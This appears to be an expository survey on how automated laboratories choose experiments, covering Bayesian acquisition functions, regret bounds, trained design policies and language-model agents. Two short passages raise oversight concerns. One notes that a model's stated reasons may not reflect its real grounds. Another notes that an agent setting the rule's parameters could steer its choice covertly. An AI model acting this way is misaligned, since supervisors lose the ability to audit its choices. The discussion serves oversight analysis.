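# Fixed acquisition rules, learned policies and language-model agents in choosing experiments: the benchmark evidence

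## How the next experiment is chosen

Automated experimentation means running a series of experiments by machine, using each result to help choose the next experiment. A self-driving laboratory is a physical installation that works this way. Robots prepare and measure the samples, and software decides which samples to prepare. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) divides the cycle into seven steps: represent current knowledge, select the next experiment, translate the selection into a protocol, execute it, analyze the data, update the model, and start again. This section covers the selection step, which can use a fixed mathematical rule, a neural network trained in advance, or a general language model of the kind behind chatbots.

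Selection matters because experiments are slow and expensive. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical materials problem as having 5 to 15 adjustable variables, such as composition ratios and temperatures. One trial can take days to weeks and cost hundreds to thousands of dollars, and researchers explore less than 0.1% of the feasible designs.

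Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, built a very simple version of the cycle. A robot pipettes red, yellow and blue food coloring and water into a small well, 250 microliters in all, and an instrument measures how much light the mixture absorbs at three wavelengths. The aim is to match a target. One campaign (a complete run of successive experiments under a set budget) consists of 48 mixtures and takes about four hours without human intervention. The selector can be replaced, and the same robot worked through the same targets once with a standard optimization method and once with a language model, Claude Opus 5.

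### The Bayesian optimization loop

The standard method is Bayesian optimization. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, gives the loop in a few lines of pseudo-code, which come to this:

1. Run a few initial experiments spread over the space of options, often at random.
2. Fit a surrogate model to all results so far. For each untried experiment it gives an expected outcome and an uncertainty.
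3. Score the untried experiments with an acquisition function, a formula that combines the expected outcome and the uncertainty.
4. Run the experiment with the highest score and add its result to the data.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then report the best option found.

In the dye campaigns the first 12 mixtures were random and the loop chose the other 36.

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions $f$ in which the values $f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)$ at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. A mean function $m(x)$ and a kernel $k(x, x')$ specify the process. The mean function gives the expected outcome before any data and is often a constant. The kernel gives the covariance between the outcomes at two points. This covariance typically shrinks as the points move apart, which encodes the assumption that similar experiments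 give similar results.

Suppose the laboratory has measured results $\mathbf{y}$ at $n$ points, with normally distributed measurement noise of variance $\sigma_n^2$. Write $\mathbf{K}$ for the matrix of kernel values among the measured points, $\mathbf{k}(x)$ for the vector of kernel values between them and a new point $x$, and $\mathbf{m}$ for the prior means. The prediction at $x$ is then normal, with mean and variance

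$$\mu(x) = m(x) + \mathbf{k}(x)^\top (\mathbf{K} + \sigma_n^2 \mathbf{I})^{-1} (\mathbf{y} - \mathbf{m})$$

$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^\top (\mathbf{K} + \sigma_n^2 \mathbf{I})^{-1} \mathbf{k}(x)$$

The mean starts from the prior guess and moves toward the results at nearby points. The variance starts at its prior value and drops by the amount that nearby measurements explain. Because $\mathbf{y}$ appears only in the formula for the mean, the uncertainty for a given kernel depends on where the laboratory has measured, not on the results. In practice, the software also re-estimates the kernel's parameters from the data, so the results do affect the uncertainty indirectly.

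### Three formulas and a case where they disagree

Expected improvement is the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best result so far, $f^+$, counting a failure to beat it as zero:

$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\, f(x) - f^+)\right] = (\mu - f^+)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu - f^+}{\sigma}$$

Here $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal. The right-hand form holds for a Gaussian process and makes the score quick to compute.

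Upper confidence bound adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the predicted mean, so that the score is an optimistic estimate:

$$\mathrm{UCB}(x) = \mu(x) + \beta\,\sigma(x)$$

A larger $\beta$ favors unfamiliar experiments (exploration) and a smaller one favors those that already look good (exploitation).

Expected information gain serves a different aim, which is to learn about some unknown quantity $\theta$. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, define it as the expected drop in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, from before the experiment to after it:

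$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\, H[p(\theta)] - H[p(\theta \mid x, y)] \,\right]$$

If $\theta$ is the whole unknown function and the surrogate is a Gaussian process, the gain from one more measurement is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 + \sigma^2(x)/\sigma_n^2)$, which grows with $\sigma$ and does not depend on $\mu$. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, therefore call the rule wasteful for a laboratory that wants the best option, since it reduces uncertainty everywhere, even where no good result is possible. Taking $\theta$ to be the location of the optimum fixes this but makes the gain harder to calculate.

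Suppose a chemist wants a high reaction yield. The best yield so far is 60%, the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and three candidates remain.

| Candidate | Predicted yield μ | Uncertainty σ | Expected improvement | Upper confidence bound (β = 2) | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64 | 1 | **4.00** | 66 | 0.11 |
| B | 60 | 5 | 1.99 | **70** | 0.99 |
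| C | 50 | 9 | 0.60 | 68 | **1.53** |

Candidate A is almost certain to beat 60, so its expected improvement is 64 − 60 = 4. For B, $z = 0$ and the expected improvement is 5 × 0.399 = 1.99. For C, $z = -1.11$ and the expected improvement is −10 × 0.133 + 9 × 0.215 = 0.60. The upper confidence bounds for A, B and C are 64 + 2, 60 + 10 and 50 + 18. The information gains, in the same order, are $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 + 1/4)$, $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 + 25/4)$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 + 81/4)$, in natural-logarithm units.

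So each formula picks a different experiment from the same predictions. Changing $\beta$ alone can also change the choice. Upper confidence bound selects A for any $\beta$ below 1, B between 1 and 2.5, and C above 2.5. Even with a fixed rule, the choice of experiment still depends a good deal on the formula and settings its writer picks.

### Proposing and committing

*Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) separates two steps that the loop above combines. The acquisition function proposes experiments by ranking the options, and a selection rule then commits one, meaning that it makes the final decision to run it. In ordinary Bayesian optimization the selection rule takes the top-ranked option, so the distinction is easy to miss. But a different selector can consider the surrogate's proposal and run something else. In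 the paper's formal scheme, only committing an experiment uses the experimental budget, while querying the surrogate, asking for proposals and changing the settings do not.

Brunzema and colleagues also define a fixed policy as a mapping from the data so far to a configuration and a next experiment, where the mapping is settled before the campaign. The configuration is the full set of choices active at a given moment: the type of surrogate, the acquisition function, the region under search, and which outcomes count as objectives and which as constraints. It can change during the campaign, but only by rules prescribed in advance. Their example is Ax, an optimization package that starts with evenly spread points and later switches to model-based search. The version of upper confidence bound that Srinivas and colleagues analyze also fits the definition, since its multiplier changes from round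 to round by a formula set beforehand.

### Fixed rules, learned policies and language-model agents

A fixed rule is a selection procedure written before the campaign, typically "run the experiment with the highest acquisition score." Its well-known weaknesses are that the common acquisition functions look only one experiment ahead and that some need heavy computation between experiments.

With a learned policy, that computation happens before the campaign. In deep adaptive design, which Rainforth and colleagues describe, a designer writes a simulator of the experiment and trains a neural network $\pi_\phi$ on many simulated campaigns. The network takes the history of experiments and results, $h_{t-1}$, and outputs the next experiment, $\pi_\phi(h_{t-1})$. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\phi$ to maximize the information gained over the whole campaign, not just the next step. Once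 trained, the network produces each choice almost instantly. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) uses the same idea. Because the network is trained only on the simulator, its choices depend on how accurate the simulator is, and Rainforth and colleagues warn that this whole family of methods can go badly wrong when the model does not match reality.

Read literally, the definition of a fixed policy also covers a trained network, because its weights stay the same during the campaign. But a person can understand a fixed rule by reading it, which isn't true of a network's weights. The formula for expected improvement, for example, fits on one line, and every term has a meaning.

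A language-model agent is a general model that reads the task and the results and chooses the next experiment. It has no built-in surrogate. In the dye campaigns, Opus 5 received the full history in one continuous conversation, could write and run Python code without limit, and then called a tool to submit a mixture. Without being told to, it used the code to fit models of its own choosing, including straight lines and several saturation curves from biochemistry, and changed its approach partway through.

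Combined systems put a language model and a conventional optimizer in the same loop, but they differ in which one makes the final choice of experiment. In Brunzema and colleagues' system, the language-model agent, Sara, makes that choice. Sara can query a Bayesian backend called lenz for predictions and proposals, tighten the search region or swap the acquisition function, and it then adopts, refines or overrides the proposal. In *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which uses similar parts, the acquisition rule makes the routine choices. The language model writes a program for the campaign, and the program runs the repetitive optimization loop with consistent settings. The language model is used again when progress needs interpreting or the campaign needs revising, and it may then also propose experiments directly.

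That safeguard is weaker if the model also controls the settings. An agent free to choose $\beta$ in the example above could make the rule select A, B or C without committing to anything itself.

### Where one selector can gain on another

When one selector beats another, the advantage has three possible sources: better prior knowledge, better updating on results, and better planning ahead. The yield table shows how these sources differ.

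Prior knowledge determines the numbers in the table before the first result. A default Gaussian process begins with the same expected yield for every experiment. A language model trained on the chemical literature may already predict a high yield for A, which helps most when the campaign is short. An experimenter can test how much of an agent's performance comes from prior knowledge by hiding what the experiment is about. Qin and colleagues called the inputs and outputs x and y to hide from Opus 5 that it was mixing colors. Brunzema and colleagues renamed the parameters of standard mathematical test functions and moved the functions' optima, because language models could otherwise solve some of them on the first try.

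Updating means revising the numbers when a result comes in. A Gaussian process does this with the two formulas given earlier, which are correct to the extent that its assumptions hold. It is less clear whether a language model does anything comparable when it reads a list of results. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) tested this directly in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* by shuffling the results so that each experiment was paired with another experiment's outcome. An agent that learns from its results should do worse when they are shuffled.

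Planning ahead means choosing an experiment partly for how its result will guide later ones. Suppose the chemist has two experiments left, and that a result at one candidate reveals nothing about the others. Expected improvement runs A and then B, for an expected total gain of about 4.6 points, ignoring measurement noise. Running B first is slightly better, because its result can determine the last experiment. If B comes out above roughly 64.5, A is unlikely to add much and the chemist can try the long shot, C; otherwise the chemist runs A. A rule that looks one step ahead does not account for the value of keeping that choice open, which here is less than a tenth of a point. Yu and colleagues generally advise against planning ahead. They argue that exact look-ahead is often intractable even for two steps, and that very precise planning often isn't worth the effort because the surrogate is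 itself an approximation. They make an exception for very small budgets.

A language model's advantage could come from prior knowledge, updating or planning, and not all of these are reasons to let the model choose the experiments. Its prior knowledge can be built into a fixed rule, for instance as a better starting mean or a shortlist of candidates, and the rule can still choose the experiments. An advantage in updating or planning would be harder to transfer this way.

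### How researchers keep score

The commonest measure is simple regret, the gap between the best possible result and the best result found so far:

$$r_t = f(x^*) - \max_{i \le t} f(x_i)$$

If the best achievable yield is 72% and the chemist has reached 60%, simple regret is 12 points. Computing it requires knowing the true optimum $x^*$, which is possible for a mathematical test function and sometimes for a replay benchmark, where "running" an experiment means looking up an existing measurement. In a working laboratory nobody knows the optimum, so researchers report the best value reached or, as Qin and colleagues do, the number of experiments needed to hit a target. Srinivas and colleagues use cumulative regret, which adds up the shortfall of every experiment. This penalizes exploration, so it is better suited to problems where every trial's result matters than to the search for one good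 catalyst.

Screening studies count hits, meaning candidates whose measured value exceeds a threshold. Gupta and colleagues typically allow 5 rounds of 128 candidates and average over 5 runs. A raw count is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the number of hits expected from random selection. One of their gene datasets has 654 hits among more than 18,000 genes, so choosing 640 genes at random would yield about 23 hits.

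These scores all depend on the budget. A selector with good prior knowledge that updates poorly can lead after 10 experiments and trail after 100, so a study that stops at 10 mostly measures prior knowledge. The budget usually counts only experiments. Brunzema and colleagues report how much text their agent processes but do not count it toward the budget, which is reasonable if an experiment takes a week but less so if it takes a second.

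Luck also affects the results because most selectors make some random choices, so careful studies repeat each campaign with different random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random draws). Brunzema and colleagues run 10 seeds and plot the median and the range of the middle half of the results. Qin and colleagues ran only one campaign per method for each of three targets. Since the Bayesian optimizer chose its first 12 mixtures at random, a lucky or unlucky start could explain part of any difference between methods on a single target.

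### Why the selector matters for safety

With an acquisition function, a person can check the choice. Möller and colleagues' software records the acquisition function, its value, the prediction and the uncertainty for every suggestion, which is enough for an auditor to see why the rule ranked an experiment where it did. Qin and colleagues saved the reason that Opus 5 gave for each mixture, but nobody can recompute a reason, and a model could give the same one for a choice it made on other grounds. This hardly matters with food coloring, but it matters much more if the equipment can make something toxic or if the experiments are steps in training a more capable AI system. A readable rule doesn't guarantee safety, because its objective may be bad, but it narrows down what a supervisor has to check. The drawback is that the rule takes more experiments. If it needs only a few more than the model,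 keeping it adds little time or expense. If it needs twice as many, at a week and a thousand dollars each, laboratories that let the model choose will get results first, and the others will be under pressure to follow them whatever they think of the risk.

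## Theory and simulation: planning ahead against one-step rules

Researchers can use theory and simulation to determine part of the performance lost by using a fixed rule, without laboratory work. In both, they can give every selector the same prior knowledge, so any remaining advantage must come from better updating or better planning. Theorems establish limits on how quickly any selector can improve under a given prior. Simulations compare rules that look one experiment ahead with policies that plan the whole campaign.

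### How much room the regret bounds leave

Srinivas and colleagues proved a guarantee for the upper-confidence-bound rule. They assume that the unknown function $f$ really is a draw from the Gaussian process that the rule uses, with a prior variance of at most 1 and a finite set $D$ of candidates. The multiplier on the uncertainty grows slowly with the round $t$:

$$\beta_t = \sqrt{2\ln\frac{|D|\,\pi^2 t^2}{6\delta}}$$

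With probability at least $1-\delta$, the cumulative regret over $T$ experiments then satisfies

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[f(x^*) - f(x_t)\right] \;\le\; \beta_T\sqrt{\frac{8\,T\,\gamma_T}{\ln(1+\sigma_n^{-2})}}$$

where $\gamma_T$ is the most information that any $T$ measurements could give about $f$.

The proof uses the band that extends $\beta_t\sigma(x)$ above and below the prediction. With this multiplier, the true function stays inside the band at every candidate in every round, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The rule picks the candidate with the highest upper edge, and that edge is at least as high as $f(x^*)$. So the shortfall in round $t$ cannot exceed the width of the band at the chosen point, $2\beta_t\sigma(x_t)$. A large shortfall requires large uncertainty at $x_t$, and measuring an uncertain point yields a lot of information. Since $T$ measurements can yield at most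 $\gamma_T$ in total, this limits how often large shortfalls can occur.

For the squared-exponential kernel, a common choice for very smooth functions, $\gamma_T$ grows only like $(\log T)^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of variables. Total regret then grows slightly faster than $\sqrt{T}$, so the average regret per experiment shrinks toward zero.

Lower bounds on regret limit how much better any other selector could do. *Tight Regret Bounds for Bayesian Optimization in One Dimension* (Scarlett, 2018) shows that with one variable and noisy results, no selector can keep expected cumulative regret below the order of $\sqrt{T}$. The bound applies to any method of choosing the next experiment from past results, including a language model, as long as the function comes from the assumed prior. So for smooth functions of one variable, no selector can beat the upper-confidence-bound rule by more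 than logarithmic factors in the long run. For some rougher functions, Scarlett found that the guarantee of Srinivas and colleagues is further from the best possible rate, but the algorithm that closes the gap is also a written procedure. *Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher, 2017) gives a similar result for the worst smooth function in several dimensions, where the upper and lower bounds again differ only by logarithmic factors.

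These results concern long campaigns, but laboratory campaigns are short. With 1,000 candidates, 50 experiments, $\delta = 0.1$ and measurement noise with a standard deviation one tenth of the prior's, $\beta_{50}$ is about 5.9 and $\gamma_{50}$ is at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 + 50 \times 100) \approx 4.3$. Even if $\gamma_{50}$ is only 4.3, the guarantee allows an average shortfall of 2.3 prior standard deviations per experiment, which random selection would often achieve on a smooth function. The logarithmic factors also matter at this length, since $\ln 50$ is about 3.9. The theorems therefore rule out an ever-growing advantage for another selector with the same prior, but that selector could still need several times fewer experiments in a campaign of 50. The theorems also do not limit the advantage of a selector with a better prior.

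### When one-step choice is nearly optimal

A different theorem compares one-step choice directly with the best possible plan, at any campaign length. It comes from Golovin and Krause (2011), in *Adaptive Submodularity*. Write $\Delta(x \mid h)$ for the expected gain from running experiment $x$ after a history of results $h$. The gain could be information or any other measure of value. The theorem requires that this expected gain is never negative, and that

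$$\Delta(x \mid h) \ge \Delta(x \mid h') \quad \text{whenever } h' \text{ adds further results to } h$$

This is a condition of diminishing returns, and it must hold after every possible set of results. When it does, the greedy policy, which always runs the experiment with the largest $\Delta$, achieves at least $1 - 1/e$ (about 63%) of the expected value of the best policy with the same number of experiments.

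If the best policy uses $T$ experiments, running them all after the greedy policy's experiments so far would close the remaining gap between the two policies. Because of diminishing returns, none of those $T$ experiments can add more on average than the best single experiment available now, so each greedy choice closes at least $1/T$ of the remaining gap. After $T$ greedy choices, at most $(1 - 1/T)^T$ of the original gap remains, which is below $1/e$. The greedy policy is therefore guaranteed at least 75% of the best policy's value for two experiments and 65% for ten. If it may run twice as many experiments as the best policy, it achieves at least $1 - 1/e^2$, or 86%. These are worst cases, and greedy choice usually does better.

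When the surrogate is a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, information about the whole of $f$ meets the condition, because the gain from a measurement depends only on where the earlier measurements were. Huan and Marzouk (2016), in *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming*, point out that earlier work on multi-step design had used this property only in linear problems with normal noise, where the results don't affect the information gain. In such problems, a laboratory gains nothing by waiting for results before choosing its next experiment.

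In other problems, a test's expected information gain can increase after an earlier result. Suppose a chemist thinks there is a 1% chance that a reagent is contaminated. A conclusive test would yield 0.08 bits of information on average, because the answer is already almost certain. If the chemist then gets a reading that is 99 times as likely with contamination as without, the probability rises to 50%, and the same test would yield one bit.

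Two experiments can also answer a question together when neither is informative alone. Suppose the chemist wants to know whether a reaction releases or absorbs heat, but there is an even chance that the sensor is wired backwards. Measuring the reaction alone reveals nothing about the direction, and neither does testing the sensor on a known reference, but doing both settles it. A rule that scores each measurement by its immediate information about the reaction gives both a zero, and ranks any experiment with a positive score above them. If the chemist also counts information about the wiring, the reference test scores one bit and the problem disappears. So a one-step rule sometimes fails because of its objective, and a better objective fixes it without any planning.

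### A sensor that is expensive to move

Huan and Marzouk built a case in which no such fix is obvious. A vehicle travels along a line to locate the source of a chemical leak. The prior puts the source near position 0, with a standard deviation of 2, and the vehicle starts at 5.5. It takes two noisy readings of the concentration and can move up to 3 units before each. The air is calm until the first reading, but by the second the wind has carried the plume 10 units to the right. The reward is the information gained about the source, minus 0.1 for each reading and minus 0.1 times the squared length of each move.

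The greedy policy chooses each reading as if it were the last. It usually drives left toward the plume for the first reading and then has to follow it back to the right. The planned policy usually starts moving right at once, which makes the first reading poor but puts it in a good position when the plume arrives. Over 1,000 simulated runs, Huan and Marzouk report an average reward of 0.07 for the greedy policy and 0.15 for the planned one, each with a standard error of 0.02. The ratio somewhat overstates the difference, because both figures are calculated after a fixed deduction of 0.2 for the two readings. Adding that back gives 0.27 and 0.35, an advantage of about 30% for the planned policy.

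The planned policy comes from dynamic programming, which works backward from the end of the campaign. Let $s$ be the current state, meaning the present beliefs about the source together with the vehicle's position. The value of being in state $s$ before reading $k$ is

$$J_k(s) = \max_{d}\; \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\, g_k(s, d) + J_{k+1}(s') \,\right]$$

where $d$ is the move, $g_k$ is the immediate reward (here always a cost), $y$ is the reading and $s'$ is the state that follows. After the last reading, the value is simply the total information gained. The software first works out what each state is worth just before the last reading, then uses those values to choose the move before it. Given the prior and the simulator, no selector of any kind can beat the exact solution of these equations on average.

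The exact solution usually can't be computed, so Huan and Marzouk approximated $J$ by fitting a quadratic formula to simulated states. With two readings, the formula has ten coefficients, for combinations of the estimated source position, the logarithm of the variance and the vehicle's location. On a linear test problem with a known best reward of 0.783, the method reached 0.75 to 0.78. So planning ahead doesn't require a neural network, and a formula with ten coefficients is nearly as easy to read as a fixed rule.

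In a variant of the problem, the vehicle also carries a precise sensor that it may use only after the variance of the source position has fallen from 4 to below 3. The planned policy puts more into an early reading near the likely source so that it can qualify to use this sensor. It qualifies in about 55% of runs and earns an average reward of 0.26, compared with 8% and 0.15 for a pair of moves computed entirely in advance. Huan and Marzouk did not run the greedy policy in this variant.

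The one-step rule fails in the first case because each move limits the next one and the wind changes at a known time. Neither condition holds in the food-coloring testbed of Qin and colleagues, where any mixture can follow any other equally easily. A laboratory that has to heat a furnace slowly, or clean a reactor before changing solvents, faces constraints more like the vehicle's.

### Training a policy on simulated campaigns

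Dynamic programming has to represent the laboratory's beliefs at every stage, which becomes impractical when there are many unknown quantities. Foster, Ivanova and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Design*, avoid this by training the network $\pi_\phi$ directly on the information gained over the whole campaign. That total can be written as

$$\mathcal{I}_T(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(h_T \mid \theta, \pi) - \log p(h_T \mid \pi)\right]$$

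The first term is the probability of the campaign's full history $h_T$ given the true value of the unknown quantity $\theta$. It is easy to compute from the simulator. The other term is the probability of the same history averaged over every value $\theta$ could have, and it is usually impractical to compute exactly.

Foster and colleagues therefore estimate the average from a sample. Their training objective, sequential prior contrastive estimation (sPCE), is

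$$\mathcal{L}_T(\pi, L) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(h_T \mid \theta_0, \pi)}{\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L} p(h_T \mid \theta_\ell, \pi)}\right]$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the value that generated the simulated history, and $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_L$ are decoys drawn independently from the prior. The numerator is the likelihood of the results under the true value, and the denominator is the average likelihood over the true value and all the decoys. The ratio is large when only the true value makes the results likely, so a network that maximizes it learns to choose experiments that distinguish the true value from the decoys. With three decoys and a history eight times as likely under the true value as under each decoy, the score is $\ln(8/2.75) = 1.07$.

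On average, this quantity never exceeds the true information gain, and it approaches the true gain as $L$ grows. It cannot exceed $\ln(L+1)$, which is 1.39 with three decoys. Leaving $\theta_0$ out of the denominator gives an upper bound, so researchers can report a range that contains the true value.

Training repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a true value and a set of decoys from the prior.
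2. Let the network choose an experiment, simulate its result with the true value, and add both to the history. Repeat this $T$ times.
3. Compute the score for the finished campaign.
4. Adjust the network's weights in the direction that raises the average score.

In the search for two hidden signal sources on a plane, Foster and colleagues used 50,000 such training steps, each with 2,000 simulated campaigns, or about 100 million campaigns in all. Training on this scale is possible only where simulation takes little compute. The method also needs a simulator with an explicit formula for the probability of each result, and experimental settings that vary continuously.

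### Was the one-step rule computed well?

The trained network's advantage over a one-step rule could come from planning or from errors in computing the rule. Ordinary selection by expected information gain requires updating the posterior after every result, and outside simple models this update is approximate. If the approximation is poor, the rule selects poor experiments for reasons unrelated to looking only one step ahead.

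Foster and colleagues tested the network on three problems. In the first, it had 30 measurements with which to locate the two sources. In the second, it chose 20 questions of the form "£R today or £100 in D days?" to learn how a person discounts delayed rewards. In the third, it chose four times at which to count infections to estimate an infection rate. Hedman, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *Step-DAD*, retrained a network on the discounting problem and added a problem in which a respondent compares ten pairs of baskets of goods. The table gives the total information gained in natural-log units, as a lower and an upper bound where the studies report both.

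| Task and number of experiments | One-step rule | Trained network | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden sources, 30 | 8.78 to 9.06 | **10.93 to 12.38** | Foster and colleagues |
| Delay discounting, 20 | 4.45 to 4.54 | **5.02 to 5.12** | Foster and colleagues |
| Delay discounting, 20 (network retrained) | 4.45 to 4.54 | **4.78 to 4.81** | Hedman and colleagues |
| Infection counts, 4 | 2.08 | 2.11 | Foster and colleagues |
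| Baskets of goods, 10 | **13.33 to 13.34** | 10.18 to 11.48 | Hedman and colleagues |

The network's largest lead over the one-step rule, 1.9 units or more in the search for hidden sources, is also the least trustworthy. The one-step rule did no better on this task than a list of 30 locations fixed before the first measurement, which scored 8.84 to 8.91. A rule that uses its results well should beat a list that ignores them. Foster and colleagues suggest that their approximation may have handled the plausible source positions badly because these form several separate clusters. At least part of the network's lead therefore probably reflects poor inference in the one-step rule.

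The infection problem has only one unknown number, and inference is much easier. The network scored 2.113 and the one-step rule 2.076, with a standard error of 0.034 on the latter, so the results don't show which is better. On delay discounting, the network beat the one-step baseline even though that baseline was an existing method partly tailored to this kind of problem. The network's lead was at least 0.49 in the original study but only 0.24 in the version retrained for 100,000 steps, so training itself introduces considerable variation.

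With the baskets of goods, the one-step rule won by at least 1.9 units, although its score has a standard error of 1.0. Respondents answer on a sliding scale, and many answers pile up at its ends. Hedman and colleagues explain that the resulting jumps in the probability formula often leave the network stuck on a mediocre strategy, even after 50,000 training steps. A trained network can therefore do worse on average than a one-step rule, even though an optimal plan cannot.

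Foster and colleagues also ran one comparison in which poor inference can't explain the result. They used a single source on a line and two measurements, a problem small enough to compute the one-step choice by numerical integration. The exact one-step rule measures first at the center of the prior and then moves left or right with equal probability. The trained network measures first at about −0.4, slightly to one side of the center, then searches the other side, and gains more information in total over the two measurements. Similarly, the best way to divide a line into three nearly equal pieces is to cut at one third and two thirds, even though the best single cut is in the middle. Planning therefore helps in this problem, but a test with two measurements gives little indication of how much it would help in a campaign of 50.

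Foster and colleagues also claim that their network is faster. It made all 30 choices in the source problem in 0.05 seconds, while the one-step rule took about two and a half hours. That makes the rule too slow for an online survey, where the next question has to appear immediately. But a laboratory whose experiments take a day can easily spare five minutes of computing per choice, and could spend even longer on improving the rule's inference.

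### Later training methods

Several groups have since changed how the network learns or what it learns to do. Blau, Bonilla and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Sequential Experimental Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced RL-BOED, which rewards the network during simulated campaigns and does not need to differentiate through the simulator. This suits experiments chosen from a discrete set. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design for Decision-Making*, trained the network to improve the decision made at the end of the campaign, since a laboratory that must pick one catalyst may not care about every parameter of its model.

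ALINE, by Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), and JADAI, by Bracher, Kühmichel and colleagues (2026), train a second component alongside the policy to infer $\theta$ from the results. In ALINE, the reward for an experiment is the increase in the log-probability that this component assigns to the true value of $\theta$. These rewards add up to the total improvement over a campaign, so training can favor an experiment with a small immediate reward if it leads to larger rewards later. The rewards are useful only once the inference component is reasonably accurate, so training begins with a period of random experiments.

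Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning*, compared several of these methods on the baskets problem, again with ten comparisons. Random selection scored 9.05, Deep Adaptive Design 11.52, ALINE 13.37 and RL-BOED 14.34. The training method evidently matters, since RL-BOED scored 2.8 units higher than Deep Adaptive Design with the same number of comparisons.

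RL-BOED's score of 14.34 does not show that the learned policy now beats the one-step rule, for which Hedman and colleagues report 13.33. Random selection scored only 2.49 in their study, so the two set-ups must differ substantially. Zhao and colleagues did not include a one-step rule on this problem. On a 20-measurement search for two sources, RL-BOED finished well below IMBUE, the system that Zhao and colleagues propose.

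Zhao and colleagues compare learned policies with accurately computed one-step rules on a problem from the psychology of perception. The experimenter presents a stimulus of chosen intensity, and the participant reports whether they noticed it. After 30 trials, the experimenter estimates the participant's threshold and how sharply detection rises around it. The two classical methods, QUEST+ and Psi-marginal, choose the stimulus that most reduces the expected uncertainty after the next answer. Because the problem has only four unknown parameters, they can calculate the expected uncertainty accurately. Over 500 simulated participants, the learned policies ALINE and IMBUE had errors similar to those of the classical methods, so planning over 30 trials gave them no clear advantage in accuracy, at least on this problem.

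### When the simulator is wrong

All of these scores come from campaigns in which experiments behave exactly as the training simulator predicts, which is not guaranteed in a real laboratory. Hedman and colleagues point out that a trained policy depends on its model in two ways, because the model both generates the practice campaigns and defines how much information each one gained. The policy's weights stay fixed after training, so it cannot correct a mismatch between the model and the real results.

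They tested this on the search for hidden sources. They trained a network under one prior, then placed the sources according to priors progressively further from it. The information the network gathered fell to essentially zero. It had learned to respond to the kinds of history its practice campaigns produced, and the histories in the test no longer resembled them.

Running a campaign for longer than the network was trained for can cause similar trouble. Foster and colleagues trained their source-finding network on campaigns of 30 measurements, and it still outperformed the baselines in somewhat longer or shorter ones. Hedman and colleagues, however, trained a network for 20 questions on delay discounting and ran it for 40, and the questions after the 16th yielded only 1.0 unit of information in total. Refitting the network during the campaign raised this to 4.2 units.

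This refitting method is called Step-DAD. The network runs the first part of the campaign as usual. The software then uses the results to update the distribution of $\theta$, simulates many continuations from it, and trains the network further on only these. The network now has to choose experiments well only for histories that can follow from the actual one, rather than for every history that might have occurred.

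In the prior-shift test, the refitted network outperformed the fixed one at every degree of shift and still gathered useful information where the fixed one gathered almost none. Refitting also helped when the simulator was correct. With one source and ten measurements, a single refit after the sixth measurement raised the total from about 7.1 to 7.8. With delay discounting, a refit after ten of the 20 questions raised the total from 4.8 to 6.7. Both refitted scores are averages over only 16 simulated histories, but gains of this size mean that the original networks' plans were far from the best available.

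Refitting adds little computation. The refit for the single-source problem took 2,500 training steps, against 50,000 for the original network, and about a minute of computing was enough for a significant gain. A network trained for only 10,000 steps and then refitted matched or beat the fully trained one whenever the refit came after the third measurement. Refitting worked best just past the middle of the campaign, when there were enough results to learn from and enough experiments left to benefit.

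On the baskets problem, refitting raised the network's score to 13.9, about level with the one-step rule's 13.3 given the uncertainty in both. An even simpler method scored 13.0. It used five questions fixed in advance, one belief update from the real data, and then five more fixed questions. The original network scored only 10.2, although it had 50,000 steps of training in planning ahead and adapts every question to the answers so far.

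An ordinary one-step rule already makes such an update after every experiment. It should therefore recover from a bad prior in much the same way as a refitted network, though Hedman and colleagues did not include one in the prior-shift test. Neither method recovers so easily if the formula linking $\theta$ to the results is wrong, for example because the signal fades with distance differently than the simulator assumes. Refitting then trains the network to plan better under the wrong formula, which the one-step rule also uses to compute its scores. Refitting also makes the network harder to supervise, because a laboratory that tests it before the campaign starts has not tested the version that chooses the later experiments.

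IMBUE, by Zhao and colleagues, handles a poor training prior by accepting better information when the campaign begins. The user can supply a histogram of plausible values for each parameter, or the records of earlier campaigns. A filter compares this information with the results so far and excludes any parts that seem inconsistent. During training, 70% of the earlier campaigns are relevant to the current one and 30% are not, so that the network learns when to rely on them.

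With the records of five similar respondents, IMBUE's score on the baskets problem rose from 13.46 to 13.93. With five unrelated respondents, it fell slightly, to 13.14. Removing the filter lowered that second score only to 12.97, so most of this robustness came from the mixed training and the way the network encodes the records. Older networks did far worse when Zhao and colleagues simply added the records to their inputs. RL-BOED, which had not been trained on such input, dropped from 14.34 to 2.56 with similar respondents' records, and those records lowered its score as much as unrelated ones did.

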